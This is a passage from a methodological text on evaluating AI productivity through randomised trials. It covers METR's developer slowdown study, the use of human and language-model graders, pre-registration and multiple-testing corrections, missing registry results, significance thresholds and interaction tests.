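An expectancy effect is a change in results caused by people's beliefs about the AI. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said blinding graders or analysts doesn't fully solve this problem. Researchers still have to decide whether behaviour driven by expectations is a distortion or an integral part of realistic AI use.

Participants' expectations distort the results if the aim is to measure what a model can do, or to compare models across trials. If one team introduces its chatbot as a breakthrough and another calls the same chatbot an unreliable prototype, their participants could get different results.

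People outside trials also know when they are using AI. Their beliefs about it affect how often they use it, how long they persist with a bad answer and whether they check a good one. A trial that removed those beliefs would measure a kind of use that doesn't occur in practice.

Neither view is completely right, because expectation in the AI arm can count as part of real use but discouragement in the control arm should not. Suppose that in the translators' trial the tool itself adds one page a day to the usual ten, and enthusiasm adds another 0.3, so the AI arm averages 11.3. The control translators are disappointed to miss out and produce only 9.8, which makes the measured effect 1.5 pages. If the firm then gives everyone the tool, it will gain 1.3 pages for as long as the enthusiasm lasts. The other 0.2 came from disappointment caused by the trial itself.

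Researchers can measure some of this by asking about expectations before assignment, recording effort in both arms, or randomly varying how they describe the tool. They can also try to keep the control arm motivated. In the Argentine trial, Cruces and colleagues based payments on each person's rank among participants with the same assignment and education level, so being without AI didn't reduce anyone's chance of a reward. This was fair, but participants had to know about it for it to sustain their effort, and the team apparently told them only that payment depended on performance.

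### METR's early-2025 trial

The 16 developers in METR's trial had an average of five years' experience on the open-source projects they worked on, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks that averaged two hours each.

As in METR's later experiment, developers submitted real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with generative AI prohibited. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time overall. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result.

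| Source | Change in task time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before assignment | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The 95% interval for the measured effect runs from a 2% to a 39% increase in completion time, according to METR (2026). For a task that would take two hours without AI, the developers' later estimate implies a time of 96 minutes with AI, while the measured effect implies about 143 minutes.

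Becker and colleagues calculated the effect with this equation:

log *T* = α + β × AI + δ × log *F* + error

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The forecast serves as a measure of difficulty, and the assignment can't have influenced it because developers made their forecasts first. The percentage change in time is *e*^β − 1, so an increase of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 and a P value of about 0.03. The adjustment reduces the raw 34% because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

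Developers recorded their own active working time, both before and after a colleague reviewed their code. Because self-reporting was a possible weakness, Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis with the length of the screen recordings. The increase in working time was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the developers' records for the same tasks. Developers were therefore good at recording how long a task took, which they could check against a clock, even though they were bad at estimating how long it would have taken under the other condition.

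About 11% of the tasks had not been through review when the study ended, and METR filled in the missing time with averages. Adding an hour of review time to all of these tasks in one condition and none in the other changed the result to a slowdown of 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the extra hour.

Expectations don't easily explain the slowdown, because the developers expected AI to make them faster. If they had wanted to confirm that belief, they would have worked faster or recorded less time when they had AI. But optimism could have slowed them down by leading them to use AI where it didn't help. Several said that being in an experiment had sometimes led them to overuse it. Those who reported experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, slowed down more than those who used it normally, but the groups were small and Becker and colleagues see no clear effect.

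Being watched may have made AI look better. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant writes that he had often lost time by opening Facebook or X while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished. He was more conscientious during the study. If others were too, AI may have slowed them even more in their ordinary work than it did in the study.

### Objections to the slowdown result

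One objection is that the study had only 16 developers, and tasks by the same person are not independent. The design effect for whole classes doesn't apply directly, because each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in their general speed largely cancel out. But AI may help some developers and hinder others, so a different 16 might have given a different average.

Becker and colleagues calculated the main interval as if the 246 tasks were independent. They found similar intervals when they allowed for clustering by developer, and somewhat wider ones when they repeatedly resampled developers and then tasks. They also argue that clustering isn't necessarily required, since they assigned AI by task and did not choose developers at random. That is reasonable for a claim about these 16 developers, but a claim about similar developers elsewhere should also account for variation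 in who takes part. Because the lower limit is only 2%, a slightly wider interval could include zero.

A rough check by developer also gives a borderline result. AI slowed down 12 of the 16 developers. If each developer had been equally likely to speed up or slow down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. This check leaves out the size of each change and gives a developer with two tasks as much weight as one with 28, so it is less sensitive than the main analysis.

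Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects that developers chose the order of their tasks after learning the assignments. Tiredness and practice could then affect the times in ways the equation doesn't allow for, so Recht considers the error bars meaningless. He would prefer a plain summary of the average times in each condition, which would show a larger slowdown of 34%, so the slowdown doesn't depend on using the equation. But if developers did their no-AI tasks when they were fresh, both figures are too high. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but say they can't rule it out. A future trial could fix the task order before assigning AI.

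The developers may also not have known the tools well enough, as only 44% had used Cursor before. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) suspects that the trial mainly measured people at the start of a steep learning curve. He points to the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was faster with AI.

Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied that some earlier studies had found gains among developers with similar or less experience with their tools. He added that more than 90% of METR's developers had prompted language models before, and that very experienced AI users may become worse at working without AI. AI would then seem more useful only because their unaided work had got worse. But he accepted that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial couldn't test.

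The paper's data give the learning-curve theory little support. The slowdown was similar among developers who had and hadn't used Cursor before, and it remained when the team left out each person's first eight AI tasks. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including him changes the estimate for the most experienced users from a speed-up of about 25% to roughly zero.

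The trial gives moderate evidence that early-2025 tools slowed these developers down on projects they knew very well. It gives much stronger evidence that they misjudged the effect, because even the lower end of the measured interval is far from their estimates. METR made the same distinction in August 2025 and considered leading with the misjudgement, but decided that this would play down a real result. The trial doesn't show that newer tools also slow developers down, and METR's late-2025 experiment lost too many developers and tasks to determine whether they do.

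### Self-reported against measured productivity

A question such as "How much time did AI save you?" is a poor primary outcome for a trial because it asks participants to estimate the effect that random assignment is meant to measure. The developers in METR's trial still believed that AI saved them 20% of their time after dozens of hours of experience. METR had also called the project the "Human Uplift Pilot", which may have encouraged them to expect a benefit.

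However, researchers can't correct other surveys by subtracting the same 39 points. This trial of 16 developers is the only study METR knows of that compared self-reports with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. The 24% and 20% also came from different questions. Developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, but gave a single overall figure at the end. Asking for an estimate after each task would have made the comparison cleaner.

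Newer surveys report much larger gains. In METR's early-2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR examined seven people who had claimed, on two or more questions, at least a tenfold increase in the value of their work. It could see public results from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. Seven extreme answers are weak evidence about the typical respondent, but they show why a team should check self-reports against actual work where it can.

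Self-reports are still useful for other purposes. Some developers in the trial said that work felt easier with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards. People may reasonably accept a slower tool that takes less effort. The developers could also predict to some extent where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the one-third of tasks where they had forecast the largest savings.

Automatic records can also mislead. Developers can produce more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, which is why METR fixed the tasks before assigning AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output had risen, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster. These data don't come from a randomised trial, so AI may not have caused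 all of the change, but they show how a measure of one person's output can leave out extra work for colleagues.

### Human graders

Completion times are easy to compare only if the finished work is of similar quality. METR could rely on projects whose reviewers rarely accept flawed code, but most trials need someone to grade an essay, a plan or a translation.

Removing names may not hide the arm, because graders can sometimes recognise AI text from its phrasing or layout. The team can test this by asking graders to guess which answers were written with AI. If half of 200 answers were written with AI and graders guess correctly for 130, they are right 65% of the time (95% interval about 58% to 72%), which is clearly better than chance. But they may have assumed that the better answers came from AI rather than recognised the style. A more direct test is to show different graders the same answer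 with a randomly chosen label, "written with AI" or "written without AI". Any average difference in marks must then come from the label or from chance.

Converting all answers to plain text removes some clues to which group wrote them, but it can also remove part of what the trial is meant to measure. Participants in the Argentine trial knew that their emails would be judged on both content and format, as they would be at work. In such a trial, one set of graders could mark the content from plain text and another could mark the original layout. Readers would then see how much of the gain came from better content and how much from better formatting.

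Agreement between graders needs more than a simple percentage. Suppose two graders each pass 80 of 100 answers, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Two people who passed 80% at random would already agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieve:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so these graders agree much less than "80%" suggests.

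Random disagreement makes a trial less precise. Suppose translation quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, and so do one grader's errors. Only half the variance in marks then reflects real differences in quality, so the reliability is 0.5. With 50 translators in each arm and a true effect of one point, the typical 95% interval changes as follows.

| Grading | Reliability | Typical 95% interval |
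|---|---|---|
| No error | 1 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| One grader | 0.5 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| Average of two graders | 0.67 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| Average of four graders | 0.8 | 0.1 to 1.9 |

With one grader, the firm would need 100 translators in each arm to match the precision of 50 with perfect grading. Low reliability also reduces the apparent effect from 0.5 to 0.35 standard deviations, because grading errors add to the spread of the marks.

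Averaging scores across graders doesn't remove a bias they all share. If they all reward fluent prose regardless of accuracy, they will agree closely and still overrate the AI arm. Differences in strictness are easier to deal with. If each grader marks a random mix of work from both arms, a harsh grader lowers both averages by about the same amount.

### Language models as graders

Some teams now have language models do part of the grading. Cruces and colleagues credit some people with AI-assisted grading procedures and others with manual grading. A model can apply the same marking scheme to thousands of answers at low cost. The report should give the model's exact version and settings, the full marking instructions and the information available to it, because changing any of these may change the marks.

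Having a model grade each answer several times shows how much its marks vary by chance, and the average is more precise than a single mark. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Also grading with models from other developers helps to find errors specific to one model, though different models may share a preference.

A model that grades answers in a trial of AI assistance may favour prose like its own. An error that raised every score equally would cancel out when the analyst compared the arms, but this bias would raise scores mostly in the AI arm and make the tool look better than it is. The risk is probably greatest when the same model helped participants write their answers.

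Researchers can detect this by having blinded humans grade a sample with enough work from both arms. Suppose the sample's average marks out of ten are as follows.

| | AI arm | Control arm | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's marks | 7.4 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Blinded humans' marks | 6.8 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The model gives both arms higher marks than the humans do, but only the extra 0.5 points for the AI arm inflate the effect. A high overall correlation between the model's marks and the humans' wouldn't rule out this bias, because a model can rank answers well and still overrate one arm. The team should therefore report the difference between model and human marks separately for each arm.

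The sample also has to be fairly large. If the difference between the two marks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across answers, an estimate of 0.5 points for the extra generosity has a 95% interval of −0.1 to 1.1 with 50 answers per arm, and 0.2 to 0.8 with 200 per arm. Finding "no significant difference" in a check of 20 answers is therefore only weak evidence that the grader treats the arms alike.

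Human graders may also like polished AI prose, so their marks aren't a perfect standard. The team can test for this preference by having a model rewrite some control answers in its own style, checking that the content hasn't changed, and grading both versions. If the rewritten answers score higher for content, the grader is rewarding style. Where possible, the trial should also include an outcome that doesn't depend on prose, such as whether the code runs or whether the email identifies the right cause of the business problem.

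## Pre-registration and multiple outcomes

Even with reliable grading, a team has to decide which measure counts as the result. "Productivity" could mean less time per task, more tasks, better work, happier workers or, in software, more code merged into the product. One trial can produce different results on different measures. At Accenture, one of the firms in the GitHub Copilot experiments, Cui and colleagues estimate that developers who used the assistant compiled their code 92% more often and submitted 18% more pull requests, but made 4% fewer commits (smaller saved changes) and had a 17% lower rate of successful compilation. Only the two compilation effects are clearly different from zero, and they could be used to support opposite conclusions about the assistant.

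The choice of outcome can reverse an experiment's conclusion. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on a business case that the team designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Without AI, 84% of consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 71% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and some training in prompting. But the two groups with AI finished sooner, and their recommendations scored 6.9 and 7.3 points for coherence, compared with 5.9 in the control arm. If the team had measured only speed and coherence, AI would have appeared to help.

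### How false positives accumulate

Suppose an AI tool has no effect at all, and a team tests *k* independent outcomes, each with a significance threshold of *a*. The chance that one test correctly finds nothing is 1 − *a*. The chance that all of them do is (1 − *a*)^*k*, so

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

| Independent outcomes tested at 0.05 | Chance of at least one false positive |
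|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

If a tool has no effect, a team that tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% significance level and publishes the best one has about a 40% chance of reporting an effect. The chance is lower when outcomes overlap, as measures of productivity usually do. Pages per day and minutes per page, for example, measure nearly the same thing, and ten outcomes that always moved together would amount to a single test.

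Even a single outcome, such as time spent on a task, leaves an analyst many choices. They can include or leave out breaks, compare averages or medians, and keep or drop people who rushed. With two options for each, there are eight ways to analyze time. Splitting the results by skill or age multiplies the number of tests further. Even honest researchers can let the results guide their choices. For example, a team that finds no effect on time can persuade itself that quality was the better measure.

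The choice of unit can also change the headline result. Some of the BCG consultants worked on product-development tasks that suited GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 without the training raised quality by 1.31 points when humans graded the work and by 1.22 points when GPT-4 graded it. As a share of the control average, the gains were 30% and 17%, because GPT-4 gave the control arm much higher marks than the human graders did.

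### Three corrections

Suppose the translators' firm tests five outcomes and gets the P values below, sorted from smallest to largest. Four are under 0.05, the limit without any correction. Each correction sets stricter limits.

| Outcome | P value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pages per day | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
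| Time per page | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Satisfaction | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Client corrections | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Findings** | 4 uncorrected | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies the result, 0.01, to every outcome. Only quality passes.

Holm's method compares each P value, from smallest to largest, with 0.05 divided by the number of outcomes not yet tested, so the limits are 0.05 ÷ 5, then 0.05 ÷ 4, and so on. Quality and pages per day pass. Time per page fails because its P value of 0.020 is above the third limit of 0.0167, and the analyst stops there.

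The Benjamini-Hochberg method sets a limit for each P value by multiplying 0.05 by the P value's rank and dividing by the number of tests. The analyst starts at the bottom of the table and moves up until a P value is within its limit. Here the first to qualify is time per page, after client corrections and satisfaction both exceed their limits, so time per page and every outcome above it count as findings.

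Bonferroni and Holm both keep the chance of *any* false positive to 5% at most. Holm never yields fewer findings than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity. Benjamini-Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee that, on average, no more than 5% of the findings will be false. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for common kinds of positive correlation. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a team screening dozens of secondary outcomes for ideas to follow up. Holm is better when somebody will act on each finding separately.

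All three methods need an honest count. If the firm tested ten outcomes and reported these five, the Bonferroni limit should have been 0.005.

### One outcome, an order or an index

A team can avoid most of the correction for multiple outcomes by choosing a single primary outcome in advance. It can then test that outcome at the full 0.05 significance level and treat the others as secondary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for this, with the primary outcome chosen to fit the decision that the trial will inform. For example, a firm that pays translators by the hour should probably choose pages per day, while a firm that loses clients over mistakes should choose the number of corrections.

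With ordered testing, the team lists its outcomes in advance and tests each at 0.05, stopping at the first one that fails. A false positive can occur only if the first outcome on the list that AI doesn't affect passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the firm had listed its outcomes in the order of the table, four would have passed, more than with any of the statistical corrections, but none would have passed if it had put client corrections first. The team therefore has to record the order before anyone sees the data.

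The third option is to combine several measures in an index. *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work* (Lippens and Van der Linden, 2026) describes a planned trial in which 307 people near the start of their careers will do four short tasks with or without a chatbot. The team will convert quality and speed on each task to standard deviation units, average the two, then average across the four tasks. This average is the only confirmatory outcome.

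An index can make a trial more sensitive. Suppose AI improves speed by 0.8 standard deviations and quality by 0.4, an average of 0.6. If speed and quality are uncorrelated across people, their average varies less than either alone, with a standard deviation of √(1/2), or about 0.71, so the effect on the index is 0.6 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.85 standard deviations. If their correlation is 0.5, the effect is about 0.69.

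But an index hides trade-offs. If AI made people half a standard deviation faster and their work half a standard deviation worse, an equally weighted index would show no effect. Equal weights are also a judgement, and few employers would value speed and quality exactly equally. Lippens and Van der Linden therefore register time and quality separately as secondary outcomes and treat any other weights as exploratory.

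### What a useful registration fixes

These choices protect against false positives only if readers can see when the team made them. A pre-registration is a public, time-stamped record of the planned design, outcomes and analysis, which the team files before seeing the data. It is more useful when it leaves fewer decisions open, and the right-hand column below shows how the translators' firm could settle most of them.

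| Item | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Productivity | Pages a day that the client's editor accepts, averaged over 20 working days |
| Sample and stopping | About 100 translators | 100 translators; nobody compares the arms until the last one finishes |
| Exclusions | We will remove poor data | We remove only duplicate accounts, and the person who checks for them can't see the assignments |
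| Analysis | We will compare the groups | Difference in average pages, adjusted for each translator's output in the month before |
| Other outcomes | We will also look at quality and satisfaction | Both are secondary, with a Holm correction across the two |
| AI | ChatGPT | One dated version; if the developer withdraws it, we stop and report the results up to that day |

The entry by Lippens and Van der Linden does most of this. It names the model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and gives the sample size calculation and the formula for the index. It also defines signs of forbidden AI use in the control arm, such as switching browser tabs, and specifies that participants who show these signs stay in the main analysis. The team filed it on 15 June 2026, the day the experiment was due to begin.

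Even this entry has gaps. The team says it will either correct its secondary tests or report them as exploratory, but it doesn't say which, and it names no method of correction. The team could therefore choose after seeing the P values. It also describes the main analysis, which covers only people who finish, as intention-to-treat.

Teams can still change their plans after registering a study. Kelly and colleagues ask them to record deviations as they happen, explain them, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. If a team changes its primary outcome after seeing the data, Kelly and colleagues want it to report results for both the old outcome and the new one.

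### A registered plan and its paper

Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment on ChatGPT is a good case for comparing plan and paper, because they listed their deviations from the plan. The working paper, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describes a pre-registered online experiment in which 444 college-educated professionals did writing tasks typical of their occupations, with incentive pay. A random half had ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the time taken by 0.8 standard deviations and raised quality by 0.4.

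*Science* published the final version, with 453 people. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023), reports at least six outcomes: a 40% saving in time, an 18% gain in quality, less inequality between workers, temporary rises in both concern and excitement about AI, and more use of ChatGPT at work two weeks later.

| Item | Plan | What happened | When it could create a false effect |
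|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 600 people | 444 in the working paper, 453 in *Science* | If the team stopped because the results looked good |
| Arms | Fixed at the start | The team added one midway | If an analyst compares late arrivals in the new arm with people who joined earlier |
| Screening | Set rules for who could join | The team changed the rules | If the change affected the arms differently |
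| Exclusions | No manual exclusions | The team removed some people by hand | If whoever removed them knew their arm or their results |

The smaller sample reduces precision only slightly. With 600 people, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. With 453, it has the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.26. Stopping early is a problem only if the team was checking the results as they came in. A team that tests after each fifth of its planned sample and stops at the first P value below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of a false positive, instead of 5%.

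That can't plausibly explain these results. With 444 people, the standard error is about 0.095 standard deviations, so the effect on quality is more than four standard errors from zero and the effect on time more than eight. By this rough calculation, the effect on quality would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for over a thousand outcomes. The team also couldn't have got its result by choosing between time and quality, because both improved, so any sensible weighting of the two shows a gain.

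A change in screening mostly affects which people the result applies to. If the new rules applied to everyone before random assignment, they changed the mix of people equally in both arms. The added arm is also harmless as long as the analyst compares people who joined in the same period.

Of the deviations, the manual exclusions could matter most, because they can remove different kinds of people from each arm. But if AI had no real effect, the team would have had to remove roughly the worst tenth of the AI arm and the best tenth of the control arm, more than 20 people from each, to produce a quality gain of 0.4 standard deviations. To produce the effect on time, they would have had to remove about a fifth of each arm. Readers can rule this out if they know how many people the team removed from each arm and why.

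So the two main results hold despite the deviations. The deviations would be much more worrying in a trial with an effect of 0.2 and a P value of 0.04, where removing a few people could change whether the result was significant.

### Outcomes promoted, added and left open

By contrast, Cui and colleagues registered the Copilot experiments on 7 October 2024, after all three had ended. The 2025 draft of the paper calls the study "post-registered". The firms shared the data after the trials, so the researchers may have had no chance to register in time. But an entry filed that late can't show which outcome they would have chosen without seeing the results.

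The pre-registration entry lists six primary outcomes and no secondary ones. The paper makes one of the six its main outcome. The P values below are calculated from the combined estimates and their standard errors.

| Registered primary outcome | Role in the paper | Effect of using Copilot (standard error) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | Main outcome | +26.1% (10.3) | 0.011 |
| Commits | Secondary interest | +13.6% (10.0) | 0.18 |
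| Builds (compiling the code) | Secondary interest | +38.4% (12.6) | 0.002 |
| Build success rate | Measure of code quality | −5.5% (3.6) | 0.13 |
| Accepted suggestions | Description of use | – | – |
| Share of developers using Copilot | Take-up | – | – |

The paper covers all six outcomes. It emphasizes pull requests, even though builds had a larger effect and a smaller P value. The researchers argue that a pull request is a natural unit of work, whereas more builds could just mean more trial and error. That reason is sensible, and it makes cherry-picking less likely.

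The strength of the evidence still depends on how many tests a reader counts. A Bonferroni correction raises the P value for pull requests from 0.011 to 0.045 if it covers the four outcomes that have estimates, and to 0.068 if it covers all six. A 2022 registration naming pull requests as the single primary outcome would have justified using the uncorrected value.

The registry entry and the paper also differ on how Microsoft assigned its developers. According to the registry, it assigned 1,521 individually, while the paper reports 616 assigned individually and the other 1,130 by team. One of these may be a clerical error. The difference matters because the standard errors depend on how many developers Microsoft assigned by team.

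Dell'Acqua and colleagues registered the design, conditions, outcomes and main analyses of their consulting experiment with the Open Science Framework, a public repository. They disclose in a footnote that the registration didn't include a detailed description of the tasks or the idea that gives the paper its title, a "jagged frontier", meaning an uneven boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it harms.

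Adding the theory later doesn't change any number, but it makes the theory an interpretation of the results rather than a prediction that came true. The missing task descriptions matter more, because the team revised the tasks several times in pretests to make sure that GPT-4 would do well on one set and badly on the other. The experiment therefore shows that consultants do worse with AI on some realistic tasks, but it can't show how common such tasks are.

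Bloom and Moore (2026) registered a workplace experiment, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, in May 2026. The experiment had begun in June 2024 and is due to run until the end of 2026. Registering this late can still constrain the researchers if they haven't looked at the outcomes yet, so they should state in the entry whether they have.

### Results missing from the economics registry

Many AI productivity experiments are in the American Economic Association's registry. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often results from that registry go missing. The team listed all 5,048 hypotheses in 317 studies registered between 2015 and 2017, then searched papers, appendices and reports for the results.

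Eight or nine years after registration, the average study had no public results for 58% of its hypotheses. Unfinished projects explain only part of this, since the average was still 48% among the 256 studies with a paper. The team counted a hypothesis as reported even if its result was in an appendix or the hypothesis had changed modestly. Only about 20% of hypotheses had an unmodified result in the main text that was not hard to find.

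*Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines, and Publication Patterns in Economics* (2025) gives interim results for 230 of the studies and examines which registered hypotheses were missing when a study had a paper. For about 31% of the missing hypotheses, the paper included the relevant arms and the outcome but not the registered comparison between them. In many other cases, an outcome or a whole arm was absent. Experts had predicted an even higher share of missing hypotheses, 76%.

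Evidence on whether researchers withhold null results is mixed. About 64% of the available results were null (P > 0.05), so economists do publish many of them. The share was 67% in working papers and 51% in the five leading journals, which suggests that journals, or authors deciding where to submit, favour positive findings. However, only 31 studies had reached those five journals.

The team also ran a randomised trial on the researchers. Its plan, *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines and Publication Patterns in Economics* (2024), sets out four arms. Researchers in the first arm had almost no contact with the team. Those in the second got an email about the importance of reporting, with a blank form. Those in the third also got a form filled in with each hypothesis and whatever the team had found. The fourth arm added an offer of 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500.

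The email and blank form recovered practically no results. The last two arms, which did about equally well, raised the share of available results by 6 percentage points (standard error 1.5). They also produced explanations for why results were missing for another 9 percentage points of hypotheses. Together, the results and explanations covered 28% of what had been missing. The newly available results were null about as often as the older ones (68% and 64%, P = 0.56).

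Authors gave explanations for 653 missing hypotheses. Most commonly, they had never collected the data (31%), hadn't done the analysis yet (20%), had too few participants for a useful test (19%), or had seen the intervention fail or never start (18%). This suggests that much of the missing material is abandoned work rather than suppressed bad results. However, the explanations cover only 48 studies, whose authors chose to reply, and people who had hidden an awkward result would have had less reason to do so.

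These studies predate chatbots, so the 58% may not apply to AI trials. Many of them registered several hypotheses. The median study had nine, which would give a 37% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent and no effect was real. In the trial, a specific list worked where a general appeal didn't, so funders could try sending each team a list of its registered outcomes with blanks for the missing results.

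The project also departed from its own plan, which had a target of about 400 studies. Under its rules, an entry filed after a trial had ended didn't count as a pre-registration, so the Copilot entry would not have qualified.

### Should the threshold be 0.005?

Kelly and colleagues want P below 0.005 for new claims because the field is young, early studies set precedents, and analysts have many choices. The cost is a larger sample. For two equal arms and an effect of *d* standard deviations, the number of people needed in each arm is

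*n* = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² ÷ *d*²

Here *z*₁ is the number of standard errors a result must reach to be significant, which is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05 and 2.81 for 0.005. *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the formula gives about 175 people per arm at 0.05 and 296 at 0.005, an increase of roughly 70%.

To see what the extra people buy, suppose researchers test 1,000 claims about AI, of which 100 are true with an effect of 0.3.

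| | 0.05, 175 per arm | 0.005, 175 per arm | 0.005, 296 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects found, out of 100 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| False positives, out of 900 | 45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of findings that are false | 36% | 8% | 5% |

With the usual threshold of 0.05, more than a third of the announced effects would be false. The stricter threshold of 0.005 also gives some protection against undisclosed testing, because ten independent tests at that level have a 4.9% chance of at least one false positive, about the same as a single test at 0.05.

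These benefits depend on how plausible the claims were beforehand. If 500 of the 1,000 were true, only 6% of findings would be false even at 0.05. That share of true claims may be more realistic for questions such as whether a good chatbot speeds up routine writing. A threshold of 0.005 is easier to justify for surprising claims.

The main danger, shown in the middle column, is that teams adopt the threshold without recruiting more people. They would then miss half of the real effects and overestimate the ones they found. With 175 people per arm, a result passes 0.005 only if the estimated effect is at least 0.3, so among the results that pass, a true effect of 0.3 would appear as 0.39 on average, compared with 0.34 under the 0.05 threshold. A stricter threshold could do harm in tests of dangerous capabilities, where the worry is missing a real effect.

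Recruiting 592 people instead of 350 also takes longer, and the model may be out of date by the end. No significance threshold corrects for bias. If control participants secretly use AI or a grader favours AI prose, a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

Among the experiments here, Noy and Zhang's main effects would easily meet the threshold, but the effect of Copilot on pull requests (p = 0.011) and the slowdown METR found among experienced developers (p ≈ 0.03) would not. Kelly and colleagues allow looser thresholds for trials with more than 1,000 people per group, but only if the team registered them in advance.

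They also say that P values measure the strength of evidence and shouldn't be used as a pass mark, and they suggest labels such as "suggestive" and "strong". This is hard to reconcile with using 0.005 to set the sample size, but it is the better part of the proposal. "Suggestive" fairly describes the Copilot and METR results, and both were worth publishing. A team that can afford only 175 people per arm would do better to register one primary outcome, report its exact P value and interval, and leave the stronger claim to a second trial.

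## How to test whether AI helps one group more than another

An average effect can hide large differences between people. If novices gain more from AI than experts do, AI narrows the gap between them, which researchers call levelling. An employer who believes in levelling might give the tool to new staff first, or stop paying extra for experience. A claim of levelling needs its own statistical test, and a trial can pass that test even when the levelling isn't real.

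### Why two P values are not enough

Suppose a firm randomly assigns 50 novice and 50 expert translators to work with AI, and the same number of each to work without it. Within each group and arm, output has a standard deviation of 2 pages a day. Novices gain 1 page a day from the AI (95% interval 0.2 to 1.8, P = 0.01), and experts gain 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4, P = 0.13). These results do not establish that AI helps novices but not experts.

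The data don't support it. The relevant quantity is the difference between the two gains, which is 0.4 pages. Each gain has a standard error of 0.4, so their difference has a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.57. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 1.5 and the P value is 0.48, so chance could easily explain the difference.

The statistician Andrew Gelman described this mistake in a blog post, *the difference* (2005), after seeing a leading political scientist make it in a talk. It can happen even when neither P value is close to 0.05. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares P values of 0.005 and 0.2, which most researchers would call strong evidence and no evidence, respectively. If they come from two groups of the same size, the two effects are only about 1.1 standard errors apart.

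*Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a well-known case, an experiment on the hormone oxytocin. People given oxytocin handed over more money in a game that involved trust (P = 0.04, one-tailed) but not in one that involved only risk (P = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether the two effects differed. Medical trials often omit this test too. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* lists four surveys, covering 1985 to 2006, in which between 6% and 43% of trials reported such a test.

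### The interaction term

The correct test is an interaction test, which compares the effects directly. An analyst usually does this with a regression:

pages = β₀ + β₁ × AI + β₂ × novice + β₃ × (AI × novice) + error

Here AI is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for the others, and novice is 1 for novices and 0 for experts. Suppose experts without AI translate 12 pages a day and novices without AI translate 8. Then β₀ is 12, β₁ is the experts' gain of 0.6, β₂ is −4, and β₃ is the extra gain for novices, 0.4. Readers can judge levelling from the interval and P value for β₃.

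In this equation, β₁ is the effect on experts only, although people often misread it as the average effect. Coding both variables as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1 makes β₁ the average effect, here 0.8 pages, and leaves β₃ unchanged.

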